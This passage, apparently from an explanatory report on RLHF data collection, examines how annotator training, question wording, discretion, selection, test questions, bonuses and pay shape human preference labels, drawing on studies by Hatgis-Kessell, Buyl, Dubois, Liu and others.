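| Trained people on one game, then tested them on another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

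In the first experiment, the researchers showed people the score without telling them to use it, and the labels still changed. People apparently took the score as a hint about what mattered. A real project could not show these scores, because they depend on the rewards the developer is trying to learn, but it might well show something else that annotators take as a hint.

The training was more elaborate. People saw the score while they played, learned to calculate it, studied a detailed example and practised with feedback. They also answered a question worded to match their training, so the training alone may not explain the effect. Each group labelled the same pairs of clips, which made the comparison between groups more precise.

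The people taught to judge by partial return did so, but their labels were comparatively poor for learning the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the known problem that labels can follow partial return and still leave the rewards ambiguous. A dataset that fits the developer's assumptions better can therefore lead to a worse system.

The third experiment tested whether training on the delivery game would carry over to the spaceship game. Only the partial-return training did. People with regret training followed regret slightly less closely than people without it, though the difference was not significant. They also reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method than the partial-return group. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game wore people out. The untrained group's judgments already fitted regret fairly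 well, so there was also less room for improvement.

Even so, the rewards learned from the regret-trained group's labels led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the untrained group's. A closer fit to regret can't explain this, since the fit hadn't improved. The researchers suggest that future training could encourage people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, since people seem to do something like this without being told to.

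In the fourth experiment, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved labels slightly towards partial return. The question about decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because people were already considering the quality of the decisions.

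A fifth experiment used the version of the game with random tunnels. The researchers had written the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to outcomes, but it unexpectedly moved labels towards regret. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. Developers therefore can't assume that a question will have its intended effect.

These results are less certain than the p-values suggest, because the tests compare individual labels, and labels from the same person are not independent. In the smaller experiments, each person gave about 50 labels, and with ten people in a group, one unusual participant supplies a tenth of that group's data. The experiment that displayed scores is the most convincing because it had about four times as many people.

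Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues emphasise that they were trying to change how people turned their wants into choices, not the wants themselves. That is a fair description of a game in which the researchers had told everyone what to want. The claim is harder to defend for chatbot answers. If a developer replaces "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer shows better judgement?" and the labels change, people may be describing the same wants more carefully, or they may be applying a different standard.

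### Choosing an answer to teach the system

People also label differently depending on what they believe the labels are for. Treiman and colleagues (2024 and 2025), cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that people often change their judgements when they believe their answers will shape a learning system. Sometimes they override their own view to instil a norm they consider desirable.

A parent might find a sarcastic answer funny but choose the polite one because children will use the chatbot. This label records how the parent wants the system to behave, not which answer the parent enjoyed. Developers should arguably be asking for this kind of label, but the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds, and someone who is trying to teach the system may exaggerate. If the parent thinks an occasional sarcastic answer would be fine but votes against every one, the system will learn to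 avoid sarcasm altogether.

A developer's explanation of the task's purpose is part of the instructions. Dubois and colleagues told annotators that they would be rating an AI model's responses, and their guideline did not mention training. Mentioning it might have changed some labels. Leaving it out doesn't fully hide the purpose, because annotators who know the industry can guess it. A developer could measure the effect of telling annotators the purpose by informing a random half of them about the training and comparing the two groups' labels.

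### What the rules leave open

Annotators must decide how a guideline applies to a particular pair, however long the guideline is. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude discretion, by analogy with judges who apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw. For each pair, the researchers take a list of principles and ask which response, if any, each principle favours. Each pair then falls into one of three situations.

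Suppose the principles are that answers should be accurate and include a safety note, and an annotator is comparing two answers about a painkiller. If one gives the right dose with the note and the other gives the wrong dose without it, the principles are in consensus. If one has only the right dose and the other has only the note, the principles conflict, and the annotator has to decide which matters more. If both have the same dose and note but differ in tone, the principles are indifferent, and the annotator can choose on any basis.

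Adding rules doesn't necessarily reduce labellers' discretion. A rule about tone would settle the third case, but it could also create a conflict when one answer is friendlier and the other is more accurate. Making a rule more specific can remove a conflict, but the rule then covers fewer pairs.

To measure how people use this latitude, Buyl and colleagues first calculate what they call arbitrariness:

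$$\text{arbitrariness} = P(\text{annotator opposes the consensus} \mid \text{consensus, and the annotator picks a side})$$

They then look at pairs on which two principles conflict and count how often annotators side with each. From these counts they compute a priority weight $w$ for every principle, using the same logistic formula that Bradley–Terry applies to outputs:

$$P(\text{annotator sides with principle } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

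If annotators side with accuracy over friendliness in 75% of conflicts, the weight for accuracy is about 1.1 higher than the weight for friendliness. To compare two annotators, or an annotator and a model, the researchers rank each one's principles by weight and calculate the share of principle pairs that the two rankings order differently.

They applied these measures to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness, safety and overall preference. They used 21 principles from an earlier project on public input into AI rules and had GPT-4o judge which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs. Where the principles were in consensus, annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In the PKU data, the figure was 14.4% for overall preference, 20.0%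 for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety.

Buyl and colleagues' conclusion that annotators often use their discretion arbitrarily is too strong for these figures. The annotators weren't instructed to apply the 21 principles, and Anthropic had told its crowdworkers to use their own intuitions. A consensus can also consist of one principle that favours a response and 20 that favour neither. If that one principle is about being helpful, an annotator who is correctly looking for harm and ignoring helpfulness will count as arbitrary.

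GPT-4o's mistakes raise the figures further. If GPT-4o and an annotator each misjudged 10% of clear pairs independently, they would disagree on 18% of them. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging even one principle, such as rejecting cruelty, takes discretion. When GPT-4o acted as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because it had supplied the judgements that made up the consensus.

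When principles conflicted in Anthropic's harmlessness data, annotators most often sided with those against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They seldom sided with being helpful, being obedient or protecting free speech. This fits their task, which was to identify harm, so this measure of their priorities seems to detect the standard they were using. They didn't favour any one principle in every conflict, which suggests that they weighed the principles against each other rather than treating one as absolute.

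In the PKU labels, annotators' priorities varied with the question they were asked about the same kind of material. The ranking of principles implied by their overall preferences differed from the helpfulness ranking on 26% of principle pairs and from the safety ranking on 32%. The margins of error are too wide to say that helpfulness dominated. An overall preference evidently combines the two qualities, but the labels don't show whether the annotators or the people who instructed them chose the balance.

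Buyl and colleagues compare current practice to a kangaroo court, because annotators have a great deal of power and nobody records their reasons. They regard discretion as unavoidable in any system of rules, so they ask developers to document how annotators use it and to publish measurements like these with each dataset. Experiments with swapped responses have shown that reasons written after the fact may be unreliable, but a record of which rule an annotator applied would still make it easier to find where a guideline is unclear.

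### Who qualifies and what they earn

A developer can impose a standard by choosing the annotators, even if the instructions don't set one. Dubois and colleagues had the five students on their team label a shared set of pairs and kept 25 on which a majority agreed. They tested applicants on these pairs and hired the 16 whose answers matched most closely. They then invited the 16 in the guideline to follow their own preferences. A majority could be only three of the five students, so the test could include pairs on which the other two disagreed. An applicant who shared the minority's preference would lose points on such a pair, just as a careless one might.

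The researchers also removed one annotator whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time, while the others matched it much more often. Choosing at random between two options would produce the same rate, so the annotator may have been careless. But the researchers also measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people, and removing the person who agreed with it least slightly raises that figure, which was 65%. If the other 15 annotators agreed with GPT-4 65% of the time and all 16 labelled the same number of comparisons, including the removed annotator would have lowered the average to about 64%. The effect is small here, but a stricter filter could make any AI judge look like a good substitute for the people who remain.

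Buyl and colleagues point out that OpenAI also used agreement with its researchers as one of four criteria for selecting InstructGPT's annotators. This makes sense if annotators are supposed to apply the researchers' judgement to more cases, but if they are supposed to represent the public, it excludes some of the people who disagree with the researchers, whom the developer most needs to hear from.

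Checking annotators against an expert after hiring them has a similar problem. In the coin-flip model that Liu and colleagues use in *How Humans Help LLMs*, an annotator who reads a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully agrees with the expert with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,\bar{c}}{2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ measures how closely the annotator's real preferences match the expert's. It is 1 if both have firm preferences and always want the same output, and 0 if their preferences are unrelated.

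Suppose one annotator reads everything carefully but shares the expert's taste on 70% of pairs, so $\bar{c} = 0.4$. Another shares the expert's taste on 90% of pairs, so $\bar{c} = 0.8$, but answers at random half the time. Both agree with the expert on 70% of pairs. A manager who looks only at agreement will treat them alike, although the first gives the developer good information about a different taste and the second wastes half the budget.

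When many pairs are close, checking more labels helps only slowly. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 inspected labels to tell committed annotators from less committed ones with reasonable confidence. They note that this is a large share of the work of an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, and that a company with enough experts to inspect that many could have them label the data instead.

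Test questions with known answers are cheaper. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most certain of the winner and hiding them among the ordinary ones. In most of the six human preference datasets they tested, the reward model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most certain.

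The researchers then tested the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Some received hidden test questions, and others received obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. In each group, the researchers compared how accurately people answered the remaining questions if they had passed every check or missed at least one. The gap was larger with the hidden questions, so they better identified careful annotators. An obvious check can catch someone who isn't reading at all, but someone who is skimming will notice it and pass.

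Choosing only very clear pairs also reduces the risk of penalising unusual tastes, since most readers should agree about a clear pair. The students' majority votes in AlpacaFarm didn't offer the same protection. But a reward model can be confident for a bad reason, such as having learned that longer answers almost always win. The pairs it is most confident about may then include some where a careful reader would prefer the shorter answer, and that reader will fail the test.

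Developers can also attach a bonus to the test, but annotators may adjust their effort in response. Suppose the bonus requires 80% correct answers. On a ten-question test, a careful annotator might fall short through bad luck, so they have reason to aim well above 80%. Luck hardly matters over 1,000 questions, so an annotator who wants to save effort can aim just above 80%. Liu and colleagues prove that if the contract keeps effort at the level the company wants, the remaining randomness in who earns the bonus shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of test questions. Going from 100 to 400 questions reduces it by a little more than half. If annotators did not adjust their effort, it would shrink exponentially.

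When annotators receive a bonus for matching an expert's opinion, they earn the most by predicting what the expert will choose. Those who disagree with the expert lose the bonus by saying so. The labels may become very consistent, but they will record what annotators expect the expert to choose rather than their own opinions.

Ordinary pay matters too. Dubois and colleagues paid \$0.25 per pair and aimed for \$15 an hour, which allows one minute per pair. An annotator who spent four minutes checking a factual claim would earn \$3.75 an hour on that pair. Under the guideline, annotators were supposed to consider accuracy, but they earned more per hour if they relied on a quick impression. An hourly rate, like the one Yasunaga and colleagues offered, doesn't penalise checking in the same way.

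### When higher agreement means better measurement

Clearer instructions can improve measurement. If two annotators want the same thing but understand "helpful" differently, explaining the word removes a disagreement that didn't come from their preferences. Their labels should then agree more often and be more accurate.

Instructions can also raise agreement by replacing one standard with another. Suppose that, without a rule, each annotator picks the answer most users want 84% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The developer then introduces a rule, such as always choosing the answer with a safety note, and annotators follow it 99% of the time. The rule selects the answer most users want on 70% of pairs.

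| | Two annotators agree | Label matches what most users want | Label matches the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators use their own judgement | 73% | 84% | 64% |
| Annotators follow the rule | 98% | 70% | 99% |

The rule makes the labels much more reliable and a better measure of compliance with the rule, but a worse measure of what users want. Collecting more labels for each comparison would widen the gap in how well labels match users' preferences. A majority of three independent annotators would match most users 93% of the time, while a majority of three rule-followers would still match them only 70% of the time, because rule-followers all make the same mistakes.

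Some developers would be right to accept that. A company that trains a medical chatbot may have decided that every answer about dosage needs a safety note, whatever users would choose. In Coyne's terms, it wants annotators to extend its judgement, so low compliance is measurement error and an annotator's dislike of safety notes is irrelevant. Outsiders can also read a written rule and object to it, which they can't do with the unspoken tastes of a few dozen contractors.

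Critics object to calling these labels human preferences. A person who picks an answer because the handbook requires it hasn't expressed a preference for it, and a company that reports that "people prefer" its new model may only have shown that trained annotators found it more compliant with the handbook. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' recommendation that developers train people to make choices that fit a mathematical model raises a related issue. This training can make the data more useful, but a good fit afterwards is no longer evidence that people naturally judge that way.

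The objection is a convincing complaint about the name but a much weaker argument against guidelines. Without guidelines, the developer still wouldn't get pure preferences, because annotators would respond to the wording of the question, the pay, the interface and whatever they assumed the developer wanted. D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026), whom Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, conclude that preference labels are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences, which makes collecting them a matter of survey design.

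Survey researchers know that there is no neutral way to ask a question, so they publish their wording and test alternatives. A developer who revises a guideline could do the same by having a random group of annotators keep using the old version and comparing both sets of labels with an outside standard. For factual answers, the standard could be the judgments of specialists who have time to check. For tone or length, it could be the choices of intended users who have never seen the guideline. The revision has improved the measurement if the new labels agree more with each other and also come closer to the outside standard, since greater agreement alone shows only that the annotators have learned the rules.
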